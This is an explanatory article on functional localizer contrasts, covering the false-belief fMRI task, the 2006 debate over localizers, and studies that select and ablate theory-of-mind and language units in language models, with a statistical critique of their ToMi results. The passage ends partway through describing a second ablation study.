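# Localizer contrasts for finding theory-of-mind and deception units in language models

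## What is a functional localizer, and what does it show in the brain?

A functional localizer is a short brain-scanning experiment that identifies the regions in an individual's brain that respond more to one kind of stimulus than to a closely matched control. Researchers run it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of nerve cell activity. They usually run it alongside another experiment to learn where in that person's brain to look. For example, vision scientists find a face-responsive patch of cortex by comparing responses to faces and objects. Another widely used localizer targets theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to oneself and others. Since 2024, researchers have applied the same procedure to language models to look for internal units that support reasoning about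 other minds. How much it can show in models depends partly on how well it works in people, where it has been used for more than twenty years and has drawn some serious criticism.

### The stories and the subtraction

The theory-of-mind localizer uses very short stories. *The neural basis of theory of mind* (Dodell-Feder, Tully and colleagues, 2013) includes one in which Barbara leaves her high-heeled shoes under her dress on the morning of a school dance and goes shopping. While she is out, her sister borrows the shoes and then puts them under Barbara's bed. The reader judges whether it is true or false that Barbara gets ready assuming her shoes are under the dress. It is true, because she has no way of knowing that they were moved. The control story has no people in it. A maritime museum displays old maps of the islands near Titan, but erosion has since worn away all but the three largest.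 The reader judges the statement that there are many islands near Titan today, which is false.

The story about Barbara is a false-belief story. The one about the islands is a false-photograph story, a term that also covers stories about maps and signs. Both require a reader to follow a few sentences, keep an outdated scene separate from the present one, answer a question and press a button. Subtracting the brain's response to photograph stories from its response to belief stories should cancel the activity due to these shared demands. It should leave the response to the difference the designers built in, which is that a person believes the outdated scene in Barbara's story.

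This comparison is the contrast. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes two or three millimetres on a side, and a statistical model estimates how strongly each voxel responds to each kind of story. For a voxel *v* the contrast is then

c(v) = β_belief(v) − β_photograph(v),

where each β is the estimated response. Voxels with a large positive c show selectivity for belief stories, meaning only that they respond more to the target than to the control.

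The cancellation is never perfect, because Barbara's story also contains two people, a family tie and a minor liberty taken at home, while the story about the islands has none of these. A region that responded to people in general would therefore pass the test. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), who introduced this localizer in *People thinking about thinking people*, already tried to separate thinking about someone's mind from registering that a person is present. In *It's the thought that counts*, Saxe and Powell (2006) tested the regions found by the localizer on new stories, some about a character's thoughts and others about bodily sensations or general social information. The region at the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes responded to the thoughts but not to hunger, pain or social background.

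If belief stories were harder than the control stories, the subtraction would also pick up effort. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, compared performance on a 24-story variant and found no significant difference in accuracy or response time between the two kinds of story. With only about two dozen participants, they could have missed a modest difference.

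### Ten minutes in the scanner

The standard version has ten stories of each kind and goes back to *fMRI item analysis in a theory of mind task* (Dodell-Feder, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2011), which examined the task story by story. In the 2013 study with Barbara's shoes, each story stayed on the screen for 11 seconds and the statement for 6, followed by a plain cross for 12 seconds. Each run had five stories of each kind and lasted 5 minutes and 2 seconds, and the full localizer took two runs. Half the statements concerned the outdated scene and half the present one, so participants couldn't do well by always reporting the same one.

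The areas that respond are the temporo-parietal junction on both sides (above and behind the ear), the precuneus (towards the back, on the inner face of each hemisphere) and the medial prefrontal cortex (also on the inner face, behind the forehead). *Functional Neuroimaging of Theory of Mind* (Koster-Hale and Saxe, 2013) shows the average map of 63 people beside the maps of three individuals. The individual maps matter because the exact location of each functional region varies between people, so averaging blurs neighbouring regions together.

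Researchers usually define the regions separately in each person. For example, in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022) started from six broad zones where an independent group of 462 people had tended to show the contrast. Within each zone, they selected the 10% of voxels with the highest contrast values for each participant. This rule gives everyone a region of the same size, which makes people comparable, but it selects a region even if the contrast had no effect in that person's brain. The team therefore also required at least 100 voxels to pass a significance threshold, which excluded four of 47 volunteers.

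The same volunteers did two more localizers, both of which have counterparts in the work on language models. The language localizer contrasts reading sentences with reading lists of pronounceable non-words, and identifies a network in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. The other localizer targets the multiple-demand network, a set of regions that respond more to hard tasks than to easy ones, across many kinds of task. Participants watched squares flash in a twelve-cell grid and had to remember eight locations in the hard version or four in the easy one. The contrast subtracts the response to the easy version from the response to the hard one.

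After identifying the regions with localizers, Paunov and colleagues played people stories, silent films and a factual text about trees, and measured how similarly each region's activity changed over time across people. In the theory-of-mind regions, activity was similar across people for anything rich in mental states, including silent films, but only weakly similar for the text about trees. In the language regions, it was more similar for speech than for film, and the similarity held even when the speech was about trees. Because a wordless cartoon drives the same voxels as the belief stories, this is good evidence that the belief stories pick out something more general than a response to belief stories.

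### The dispute of 2006

In 2006 the journal *NeuroImage* published a critique of this method, a defence and a reply. In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) argued that a localizer is a piece taken out of a larger factorial experiment, in which every level of one factor is combined with every level of another.

For example, suppose a researcher wants to know whether belief regions work differently when people hear a story instead of reading it. With a localizer, the researcher finds the regions using written belief and photograph stories, then compares written with spoken belief stories inside them. A factorial design would present belief and photograph stories in both written and spoken form in one session. The researcher using the localizer assumes that the difference between belief and photograph stories stays the same when the stories are spoken,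 which only the factorial design can test.

Friston and Henson (2006) close *Commentary on: Divide and conquer* by objecting that a separate localizer assumes a region's selectivity does not depend on context, when in many situations it does. They add that averaging over a region gives an unbiased estimate only if all its voxels respond alike. If two people use anatomically different regions for the same job, a method that defines regions purely by function will treat them as the same region and miss the anatomical difference. Studying a single region also cannot show that an effect is specific to it, because unexamined regions may respond the same way.

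Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) defended the method in *Divide and conquer*. They argued that it assumes little, since it only needs the response profile to be a better guide than map coordinates to "the same place" in two brains, as it plainly is for many areas. They left it to further experiments to determine whether a region is uniform inside or a real component of the mind, and wrote that a name for a region "is a tool, not a conclusion". They also stressed the need to select a region with one set of data and test it with another. If a researcher picks the voxel with the largest difference between tasks A and B and then reports that difference as the finding, the same noise affects both the selection and the result. Selecting data by a result and then testing that result on the same data is called circular analysis, and a separate localizer run prevents it.

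Saxe and colleagues claimed that testing a handful of regions instead of tens of thousands of voxels gives a massive gain in statistical power. Friston and Henson called that "nonsense", and they were right on this narrow point, because the gain comes from searching a smaller volume, and a whole-brain analysis can restrict its search in the same way. They also pointed out that a factorial design avoids circularity, because researchers use the localizing effect only to choose voxels and then test other effects that are statistically independent of it.

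They also said that measuring the localizing effect again in fresh data has no advantage, which seems too strong. Saxe and colleagues had described an experiment in which Epstein and Kanwisher located a region that responds to pictures of places, then showed furnished rooms again, along with the same rooms emptied. The empty rooms produced just as strong a response, so the layout of the space was apparently enough to explain it. That conclusion required a new, unbiased measurement of the response to furnished rooms.

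The defenders had a weaker answer to the objection about context. They said that a full factorial design uses scanning time on combinations nobody cares about, and recommended using factorial designs together with localizers. This is reasonable advice, but it does not show that selectivity found in one task will hold in another.

Researchers still use functionally defined regions, although Friston and Henson suspected that these would disappear from the field within several years. The 2025 study *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* still uses the belief and photograph stories, with four runs and more than twenty minutes of scanning per person, but it averages their contrast with one between emotional and physical pain.

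### Finding the region and measuring the ability

A localizer can reliably find the same brain region without measuring how well anyone reasons about minds. The evidence for this reliability is strong. Saxe (2024) recalls that from about 2000 onwards, labs in different countries kept finding basically the same group of areas, even with different tasks and scanners. In *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample*, Dufour, Redcay and colleagues (2013) had data from 462 neurotypical adults and describe the activation as highly reliable across individuals. Comparing scenes about characters' thoughts with scenes of physical pain in an animated film picks out similar regions without any reading.

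Agreement between groups of people does not show that a localizer gives the same result twice in one person. Saxe and colleagues called the position and selectivity of functional regions strikingly consistent across scanning sessions, but the study they cited concerned visual areas. Localizers can also fail. In *Taking common ground into account*, Vanlangendonck, Willems and Hagoort (2018) ran the belief stories together with a localizer for cognitive control based on the Stroop task, in which the meaning of a word interferes with naming its colour. The Stroop contrast produced no significant clusters, so they had to drop the analyses that depended on it.

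Spunt and Adolphs (2014), however, argue in *Validating the Why/How contrast for functional MRI studies of Theory of Mind* that the single theory-of-mind network may be an abstraction, and that two common theory-of-mind tasks engage largely distinct systems. This is compatible with Saxe's observation if different tasks activate neighbouring patches that look like one area on a group map. The belief stories would then localize only one part of theory of mind.

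There is less evidence on whether the size of the response tracks ability. Hortensius, Kent and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, wanted to use the belief stories as a behavioural test but noted that nobody had validated them as a measure of false-belief reasoning. So they reanalysed data from 86 people who had done the task in the scanner. Those with more activity across the network answered more of the false-belief questions correctly (a correlation of 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.59) and answered faster (−0.30 with response time). Squaring these correlations shows that activity shares about 18% of its variation with accuracy and 9% with response time. Activity and performance were also measured at the same time, so an alert participant would probably score higher on both. Hortensius and colleagues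 took the result as support for using the task as a rough proxy, and it supports little more than that.

In other groups of participants, brain activity does not always match theory-of-mind ability. Dufour and colleagues also scanned 31 adults with autism, a condition associated with difficulty in reading other minds, and found activation similar to that of the neurotypical adults. In the 2013 study that used Barbara's story, 20 people with schizophrenia showed a weaker response in the medial prefrontal cortex than 18 controls but answered the questions equally well. The expected link was clearer in children. Gweon, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2012), in *Theory of Mind Performance in Children Correlates With Functional Specialization*, found that the temporo-parietal junction responds more specifically to mental states as children age from 5 to 11, and that children with greater specialization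 tend to do better on theory-of-mind tasks. This result is suggestive, since the sample had 20 children.

### Why try it on a language model?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, usually transformer blocks, and each layer revises it using information from earlier tokens. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token from the last layer's output.

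An activation is the value one of these internal numbers takes on a particular input. In the localizer studies, a unit is one coordinate of the vector a transformer block outputs. Units are counted separately at each layer, so coordinate 17 in layer 5 and coordinate 17 in layer 6 are two units. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. Ablation means disabling chosen units, by setting their activations to zero (zero ablation) or to their average (mean ablation), and measuring what the model can no longer do.

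A language model seems to offer much better conditions for a localizer than a brain scanner does. Saxe and colleagues point out that a single voxel averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. The scanner also measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity by seconds. In a model, a researcher can read every unit exactly at every token. There is also no head movement, and no volunteer who gets tired after twenty stories.

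The larger advantage of studying a model is that researchers can ablate, or switch off, exactly the units that the contrast selected. Scanning studies show that the temporo-parietal junction responds during belief stories, but they cannot show that people need it to understand them. The closest equivalents to ablation in people are strokes and other injuries, whose location researchers can't choose, and magnetic stimulation, which briefly disturbs a patch of cortex. With a model, a researcher can switch off the selected units, run the same stories again and count the errors, then restore those units and switch off an equal number of others for comparison.

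However, the stories are the same. The story about Barbara and her sister mentions people, while the one about the islands doesn't, so the subtraction can't distinguish a unit that responds to mentions of people from one that responds to beliefs, however precisely the units are measured.

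## How is a localizer run on a language model?

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran three brain-imaging localizers on language models with few changes. They used sentences and non-words for the language localizer, ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories for the theory-of-mind localizer, and easy and hard sums for the multiple-demand localizer. The stories kept the instructions written for volunteers in the scanner, so the models' input included an instruction to press button 1 for true and button 2 for false. Later studies of theory-of-mind units start from the same procedure and change a few steps.

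### The procedure

1. Present the stimuli. Give the model each target text and each control text separately.
2. Record the vector that every transformer block outputs, at every token.
3. Reduce each text to one number per unit, either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens.
4. For every unit, compare its numbers for the target texts with its numbers for the control texts, using a statistic called Welch's t.
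5. Rank the units of all layers in a single list, from the highest t to the lowest.
6. Keep the top 1%.
7. Set those units to zero every time the model runs.
8. Retest the model on a separate benchmark. Then restore the units, set an equal number of randomly chosen units to zero, and test again.

Steps 1 to 6 select units whether or not the model understands anything. The theory-of-mind prompts include the correct answer, so these steps don't test whether the model could have found it. The code of AlKhamissi and colleagues also has an option for localizing units in an untrained model, and keeping the top 1% selects units there too. Evidence that the units do something has to come from steps 7 and 8.

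Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, write out the statistic in full. For one unit it is

t = (m_T − m_C) / √(s_T²/n_T + s_C²/n_C),

where m_T and m_C are the unit's mean activations for target and control texts, s_T² and s_C² are the variances around those means, and n_T and n_C are the numbers of texts. The top line is the contrast from the scanner, a simple subtraction. The bottom line estimates how much that difference would vary by chance if the researcher used other texts of the same two kinds.

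Here is an example with invented activations. Suppose a unit has the values 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 0.6 for five belief stories, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 for five photograph stories. The means are 1.0 and 0.4, so the difference is 0.6. The variances, dividing the summed squared deviations by four, are 0.1 and 0.025. Then

t = 0.6 / √(0.1/5 + 0.025/5) = 0.6 / 0.158 ≈ 3.8.

Multiplying all ten activations by 20 leaves t at 3.8, because the difference and the spread grow together. A high t therefore indicates a consistent difference, but not necessarily a large one. t also rises with the number of texts. With the same means and variances but 240 texts of each kind, it would be about 26. Adding texts doesn't favour any unit in the ranking, but it makes each unit's rank depend less on chance. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the small number of stories may explain why their theory-of-mind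 units were scattered across the layers, while the language units clustered.

### What a unit is

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested has 32 layers and 131,072 units, so the top 1% is 1,310 units, rounded down.

It is tempting to picture these as 131,072 separate parts, like cells in a brain. They are much less separate than that. As Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, explain, each component of a transformer adds its output to its input, so the input to any component is the sum of what all the earlier ones produced. If x_5 is the vector after block 5, then

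x_6 = x_5 + (what block 6 adds).

This running sum is called the residual stream, and a unit is one of its coordinates, measured after one block. Suppose coordinate 17 is 3.0 after block 5, and block 6 adds 0.1 to make it 3.1. If belief stories raised the coordinate after block 5, they very probably raised it after block 6 too. The localizer counts these as two selective units, although block 6 contributed almost nothing.

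The size of a selected set can therefore mislead about how many different coordinates it contains. Just 41 coordinates, chosen at all 32 layers, would be enough to fill the Llama model's quota of 1,310 units, but the quota could also include 1,310 different coordinates, each chosen at one layer.

A unit is a coordinate of the residual stream, not a neuron in the usual sense. A transformer's neurons sit inside its blocks, in a part called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum, passes it through a nonlinear function and writes the result to many coordinates of the residual stream. The blocks also contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens and write to the same coordinates. A selective unit therefore carries information that many neurons and attention heads may have written.

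Researchers can also run the contrast on the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP before these are added to the residual stream. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did this for 67 English constructions in seven models, contrasting grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. Agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, mostly involved MLP outputs. Constructions that link distant parts of a sentence, such as a question word and the gap it fills, mostly involved attention outputs. Researchers can't see this difference in the residual stream alone, because it sums both kinds of output.

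Testing coordinates one at a time can also miss something the model represents as a pattern across thousands of coordinates, each of which shifts only slightly. Each coordinate's t might be unremarkable, even though a weighted sum of the coordinates would separate belief stories from photograph stories without error. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss such patterns.

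Ablation also works differently on a running sum than on a separate part. Setting coordinate 17 to zero after block 5 erases everything that the token's initial vector and the first five blocks contributed to it. Block 6 can then add to the coordinate again, unless the researcher also zeroes it after that block.

### Choices that change the result

AlKhamissi and colleagues used the last token for the language localizer and the average over all tokens for the stories and sums. The vector at each token can reflect only the text up to that point. In the story about Barbara's shoes, the tokens before her sister borrows the shoes can't carry information about a false belief, yet they count as much in the average as the later ones. Averaging also favours units that respond to words that appear throughout a belief story, such as names and pronouns.

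At the last token, the model has processed the whole text, but it is also computing its next word. A unit that helps to produce a particular answer could therefore be mistaken for a belief unit if that answer is more common in one condition. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, recorded activations at the last token before the model has to answer. Both options are defensible, but they may select different units.

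**Signed or absolute values.** Activations can be negative. Suppose a unit stays near −1.0 for belief stories and near −0.4 for photograph stories. Its t is negative, so it ranks near the bottom. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who say they follow the method of *The LLM Language Network*, take the absolute value of every activation before computing t. The values become 1.0 and 0.4, and the unit moves to near the top. But the contrast then misses a unit that stays near +0.5 for belief stories and near −0.5 for photograph stories, because both become 0.5, even though the signed values separate the two kinds of story perfectly.

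Tsvilodub and colleagues instead rank the significant units by the absolute value of t. Their theory-of-mind units can therefore include some that respond more to the control stories and so are not selective for theory of mind.

The sign of t also matters for the comparison units. Jamaa and colleagues compare the top 1% of units with the bottom 1%, which they describe as the least activated. Their written definition selects the units with the lowest t. If t is signed, its lowest values are strongly negative, so the bottom units would be those that most consistently respond more strongly to the photograph stories, and they would not be a neutral comparison. Tsvilodub and colleagues use units with a t close to zero for their control ablation, which suits the purpose better.

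Keeping the top 1% of units has the same drawback as keeping the top 10% of a person's voxels, since it returns units even if the contrast had no effect. *TopoLM* (2024), which describes a language model whose units lie on a simulated sheet of brain tissue, instead selects every unit with p below 0.05 after a correction that limits the share of false positives among the selected units. Without a correction, about 6,550 of the Llama model's 131,072 units would pass by chance even if the contrast affected none of them, five times as many as the 1% rule keeps. Tsvilodub and colleagues require significance and also cap the set at 1%.

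An effect can pass a threshold and still be small. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports highly significant selectivity for both language and theory of mind in a model of a similar design. The gap between target and control responses was 1.39 standard deviations for language and 0.15 for theory of mind. At 0.15, the two sets of responses overlap almost completely.

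The size of the set also affects how much the selection matters. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the top 0.5% of units for each construction, accuracy on grammar fell by 5.3 percentage points on average, against 1.0 for random units. The drops were 7.6 and 1.7 points at 1%, and 15.2 and 12.7 at 5%, where ablating random units did nearly as much damage as ablating the selected ones.

**Paired or unpaired texts.** The ten belief stories and ten photograph stories have different plots, so Welch's t-test compares them as two separate groups. If each control text is paired with a target text that has the same plot, a researcher can compute the difference within each pair and test whether the mean difference is zero. If the invented activations above came from five such pairs, in the order given, the differences would be 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and t would rise from 3.8 to about 8.5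 because variation between plots would no longer count as noise.

Tsvilodub and colleagues built two of their four stimulus sets this way. In one pair, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a glitch records the offer as 1 euro, and Ben angrily rejects it. The target version asks what Ben believes about the offer and the control version asks how much money Ben will have. Since the same people appear in both, a unit that merely responds to mentions of people gains nothing. (The team also tries a stricter score, the minimum statistic, which rates each unit by its weakest result across several pairs of conditions.)

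These variants all rank units by how differently they respond to two kinds of text. Another approach ranks units by their estimated influence on the model's output, which is closer to what ablation tests. It multiplies each activation by its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if that activation changed slightly. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) applied this approach to 17 models to find units for Chinese and units for English. Removing the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English units clearly hurt English more than Chinese in only five. Which language showed the effect, and how cleanly, depended on the measure of importance.

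To ablate a unit, AlKhamissi and colleagues replace its activation with zero. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their ablations with a mean value instead. The selected units again caused more damage than random ones, but by a smaller margin (7.9 points against 5.8). This is a weak check on whether the zeros themselves cause the damage, because the mean was a single number taken over all units in all layers, and it was almost zero in five of the seven models.

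### The best case: language

The language localizer has far more material than the theory-of-mind one. AlKhamissi and colleagues presented 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, whereas a volunteer in the scanner typically sees 96 sentences and strings. Models break non-words into several tokens, so the team cut every stimulus to twelve tokens to keep the lengths similar. This probably left most of each sentence but only the first few non-words of each string, and the last token may often have been a fragment of a non-word. The contrast may therefore reflect familiar spelling as well as grammar and meaning.

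They then ablated the selected units in ten models with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters and averaged the results across three benchmarks. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, for example by checking whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. GLUE tests broader language understanding, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another.

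Removing only 0.125% of the units produced a large effect, with a Cohen's d of 0.8, meaning that the average score fell by 0.8 standard deviations. For the same number of random units, d was 0.1. In percentage points, the average loss over the ten models was about 12 for language units and 0.3 for random ones. At 1% of units it was about 28 and 2. The models differed widely, as these average scores from AlKhamissi and colleagues show:

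| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 77.7 | 54.9 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

Removing 0.125% of units lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points (46 units) but the Llama model's by only 1.6 points (163 units). The main result at 0.125% therefore holds on average but not for every model. At 1%, removing language units lowered performance far more than removing random units in all ten models. Hanna and colleagues argue that zeroing outlier dimensions, the few coordinates with far larger values than the rest, could explain such losses even if the models have no language network.

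Text generated by the models illustrates the 1% result. Given "The quick brown fox", every intact model continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" and the Llama model repeated "of An O". After random ablation, four of the five models shown still finished the sentence correctly, while Gemma-2B ended it with a lazy lamb instead of a lazy dog.

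Within GLUE, the damage was much greater for judging a sentence's acceptability and sentiment than for two of the inference tasks. The paper suggests that those inference tasks may rely on other units. Low starting scores on those tasks could produce the same pattern, because scores already near chance have little room to fall.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also checked whether the units behave like the language regions of the human brain. They tested the units on new sentences, scrambled words, nonsense sentences with real grammar ("the bonter melivered the perlen") and scrambled non-words. The brain's language regions respond most to real sentences and least to scrambled non-words, with the other two in between. The selected units showed a similar pattern, but randomly chosen units did not. The selected units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic, computer code or random characters.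 This comparison is better evidence of selectivity than the original contrast, because code and arithmetic were not used to choose the units.

The comparison with brain recordings is weaker. The team trained a regression to predict activity in people's language regions from the activations of a model reading the same sentences, then correlated predicted with actual activity on sentences not used in training. With small sets, the language units predicted brain activity better than random units. In one of the two datasets, a permutation test (which shuffles the labels many times to see what chance would produce) found a significant advantage only up to 0.0625% of units, or 81 units in the Llama model. In the other, the advantage lasted up to 0.25%. At 1%, the size that reduced the models to gibberish, neither dataset showed a significant difference. One plausible reason is that the residual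 stream is so redundant that any thousand of its coordinates carry much the same information.

People with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can often still do arithmetic, reason and understand what others believe, provided the damage is confined to the language areas. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a language model receives everything as text, so without its language units it fails at any task put to it in words. This difference matters for any localizer aimed at a higher ability. When the team removed theory-of-mind units, the results varied from model to model, and even a clear loss on belief questions could have come from damage to reading. To distinguish a loss of theory of mind from a loss of reading, a researcher has to show that the model can still follow the story.

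## Does removing theory-of-mind units impair belief reasoning?

Two studies have tested this with the original ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories, and they reached different conclusions. AlKhamissi and colleagues report the expected loss in four of ten models. Jamaa and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the first study, found no such loss across eleven models. However, the first result is weaker than its summary suggests, and the two studies' scores differ much less than their conclusions do.

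### Four models out of ten

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten instruction-following models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They removed the top 1% of theory-of-mind units and, as a control, averaged the results of removing three random sets of units.

The test questions came from ToMi, a benchmark that Matthew Le and colleagues published in 2019. A program assembles its short stories from a few types of sentence. *TimeToM* (2024) gives the example question "Where will Anne look for celery?" If Anne leaves the room while the celery is in a basket, and Sally then moves it to a box, this is a false-belief question and the right answer is the basket. If Anne stays and watches, it is a true-belief question and the right answer is the box. AlKhamissi and colleagues used 231 false-belief and 389 true-belief questions, each with two possible answers. They counted whichever answer the model gave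 a higher probability as its choice, so guessing scores about 50%.

Both kinds of question require a model to read the same sort of story. If removing the units hurts only the false-belief answers, a general failure to read is an unlikely explanation. The appendix gives these percentages of correct answers:

| Model | False belief, intact | Theory-of-mind units removed | Random units removed | True belief, intact | Theory-of-mind units removed | Random units removed |
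|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 63.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 85.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 46.0 | 45.5 | 48.4 |
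| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 86.4 | 98.5 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 41.7 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 60.1 |

From these scores, the four models with the expected drop appear to be the first four in the table. Removing their theory-of-mind units lowered false-belief accuracy by 14 to 16 percentage points, compared with 4 to 10 for removing random units. Their true-belief accuracy fell by only half a point on average. This is the expected pattern if the units support reasoning about beliefs.

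The remaining models don't share a pattern. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy fell from 51% to 18% whichever units the team removed. Removing random units lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 35 points, while removing theory-of-mind units lowered it by only 5. With three random draws, it is hard to tell whether removing a typical random set does this much damage or whether one draw included units the model depends on. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon-7B, removing theory-of-mind units changed false-belief accuracy by 3 points or less, while removing random units raised it.

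### How the four became a group

The paper's opening figure shows a significant effect for a group of four models and no significant effect for the other six. According to a later caption, removing theory-of-mind units from the models in the first group hurt their false-belief answers more than removing random units did. So the analysis is circular, because it grouped the models by the same outcome it then tested for significance. Even if removing either kind of unit did equal harm and the models differed only by chance, the four of ten models with the largest differences in harm would average about 0.9 standard deviations above zero.

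The printed significance level is also ambiguous. The paper, like its first version, gives p < 5⁻⁵, which literally means 0.00032. AlKhamissi and colleagues probably meant 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.00005, because they give the corresponding value for arithmetic as 5⁻², and 5 × 10⁻² is the conventional threshold of 0.05. Both readings are far below that threshold, but neither is reliable for a group chosen this way.

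Without the grouping, the effect is much less clear. Over all ten models, false-belief accuracy fell by an average of 10.8 points after removal of theory-of-mind units and 7.9 points after removal of random units. A paired t-test on the ten differences gives p ≈ 0.5. Most of the uncertainty comes from Qwen2.5-3B, which lost 35 points when random units were removed. Without that model, the average gap rises from 2.9 to 6.6 points and p falls to about 0.005. Dropping a model because its result doesn't fit would repeat the original mistake, so the lower p-value doesn't establish an effect. The results from all ten models are compatible with either a modest real effect or none.

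When the team removed the top 2% of units instead of the top 1%, the four models again lost more accuracy without their theory-of-mind units than without random ones. This is only weak confirmation, because the top 2% includes the top 1%. The results for other models changed. Phi-3.5-Mini, which had shown no difference at 1%, fell to 7% accuracy without its theory-of-mind units and to 28% without random ones. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, with 90% accuracy without its theory-of-mind units and 60% without random ones. Which models appear to have theory-of-mind units therefore depends on the cutoff.

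### Lost understanding or a change of habit?

False-belief accuracy can also change for reasons that have little to do with belief. A model that always names the object's current location would answer every true-belief question correctly and every false-belief question wrongly. The intact Llama-3.2-3B comes close to this, scoring 93% on true beliefs and 10% on false ones. When random damage raised its false-belief score to 17%, its true-belief score fell to 86%. The damage presumably made its answers less one-sided rather than improving its theory of mind.

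Averaging the two scores cancels most of this bias. Removing theory-of-mind units lowered this average by a mean of 4.9 points across the ten models, and removing random units lowered it by 4.8. In Llama-2-13B, one of the four models with the expected drop, removing random units lowered it slightly more than removing theory-of-mind units did.

This does not refute the original interpretation. A model that could follow the story but could no longer represent Anne's belief might well answer with the celery's real location. Its false-belief score would fall, while its true-belief score would stay about the same or rise. But a model that had only become more likely to name the last place mentioned would produce the same scores.

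Besides belief questions, ToMi has questions about where the object really is and where it was at the beginning, which could help to separate these cases. If a damaged model still answered both correctly but got Anne's belief wrong, that would rule out a failure to read or remember the story. A plain preference for the last place mentioned would cause errors on the question about the beginning. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested only first-order belief questions, which concern what one character believes about the world.

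### The same test for arithmetic

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran a parallel test of the multiple-demand localizer, which contrasts 100 hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15. They tested the models on 4,914 multiple-choice questions from the MATH benchmark, which has five levels of difficulty. If the selected units serve demanding thought in general, removing them should lower performance more on harder questions.

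The paper reports this pattern in Llama-2-13B, Gemma-1.1-7B and Phi-3.5-Mini, but its appendix supports it only for Llama-2-13B, which gained 3 points on the easiest questions and lost 6 on the hardest. Phi-3.5-Mini lost 14 points on the easiest questions and 5 on the hardest, the reverse of the prediction. Gemma-1.1-7B lost between 3 and 5 points at every level, with no clear trend.

Across all ten models, removing the multiple-demand units lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and removing random units lowered it by 1.8. Accuracy could not fall much in several models because they already scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With no units removed, Falcon-7B scored 24.8%, Llama-2-7B 28.0% and Llama-2-13B 29.4%.

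### The second study

To test this more systematically, Jamaa and colleagues applied the same two localizers to larger models (up to 72 billion parameters for the belief questions) and added two benchmarks less formulaic than ToMi.

The stories in *OpenToM* (2024) are also about an object that somebody moves, but the characters have personalities and intentions. Language models drafted the stories and people revised them. In *FANToM* (2023), by Kim, Sclar and colleagues, several people hold a conversation, and some of them leave and come back, missing part of what the others said. The questions test whether a model keeps track of who knows what. Jamaa and colleagues used 686 questions from OpenToM, 642 from FANToM and the 231 false-belief questions from ToMi.

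For each model, they removed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, and 15 random sets of the same size. Using 15 random sets should give a steadier baseline than using three. They then compared the losses across the eleven language models with paired t-tests.

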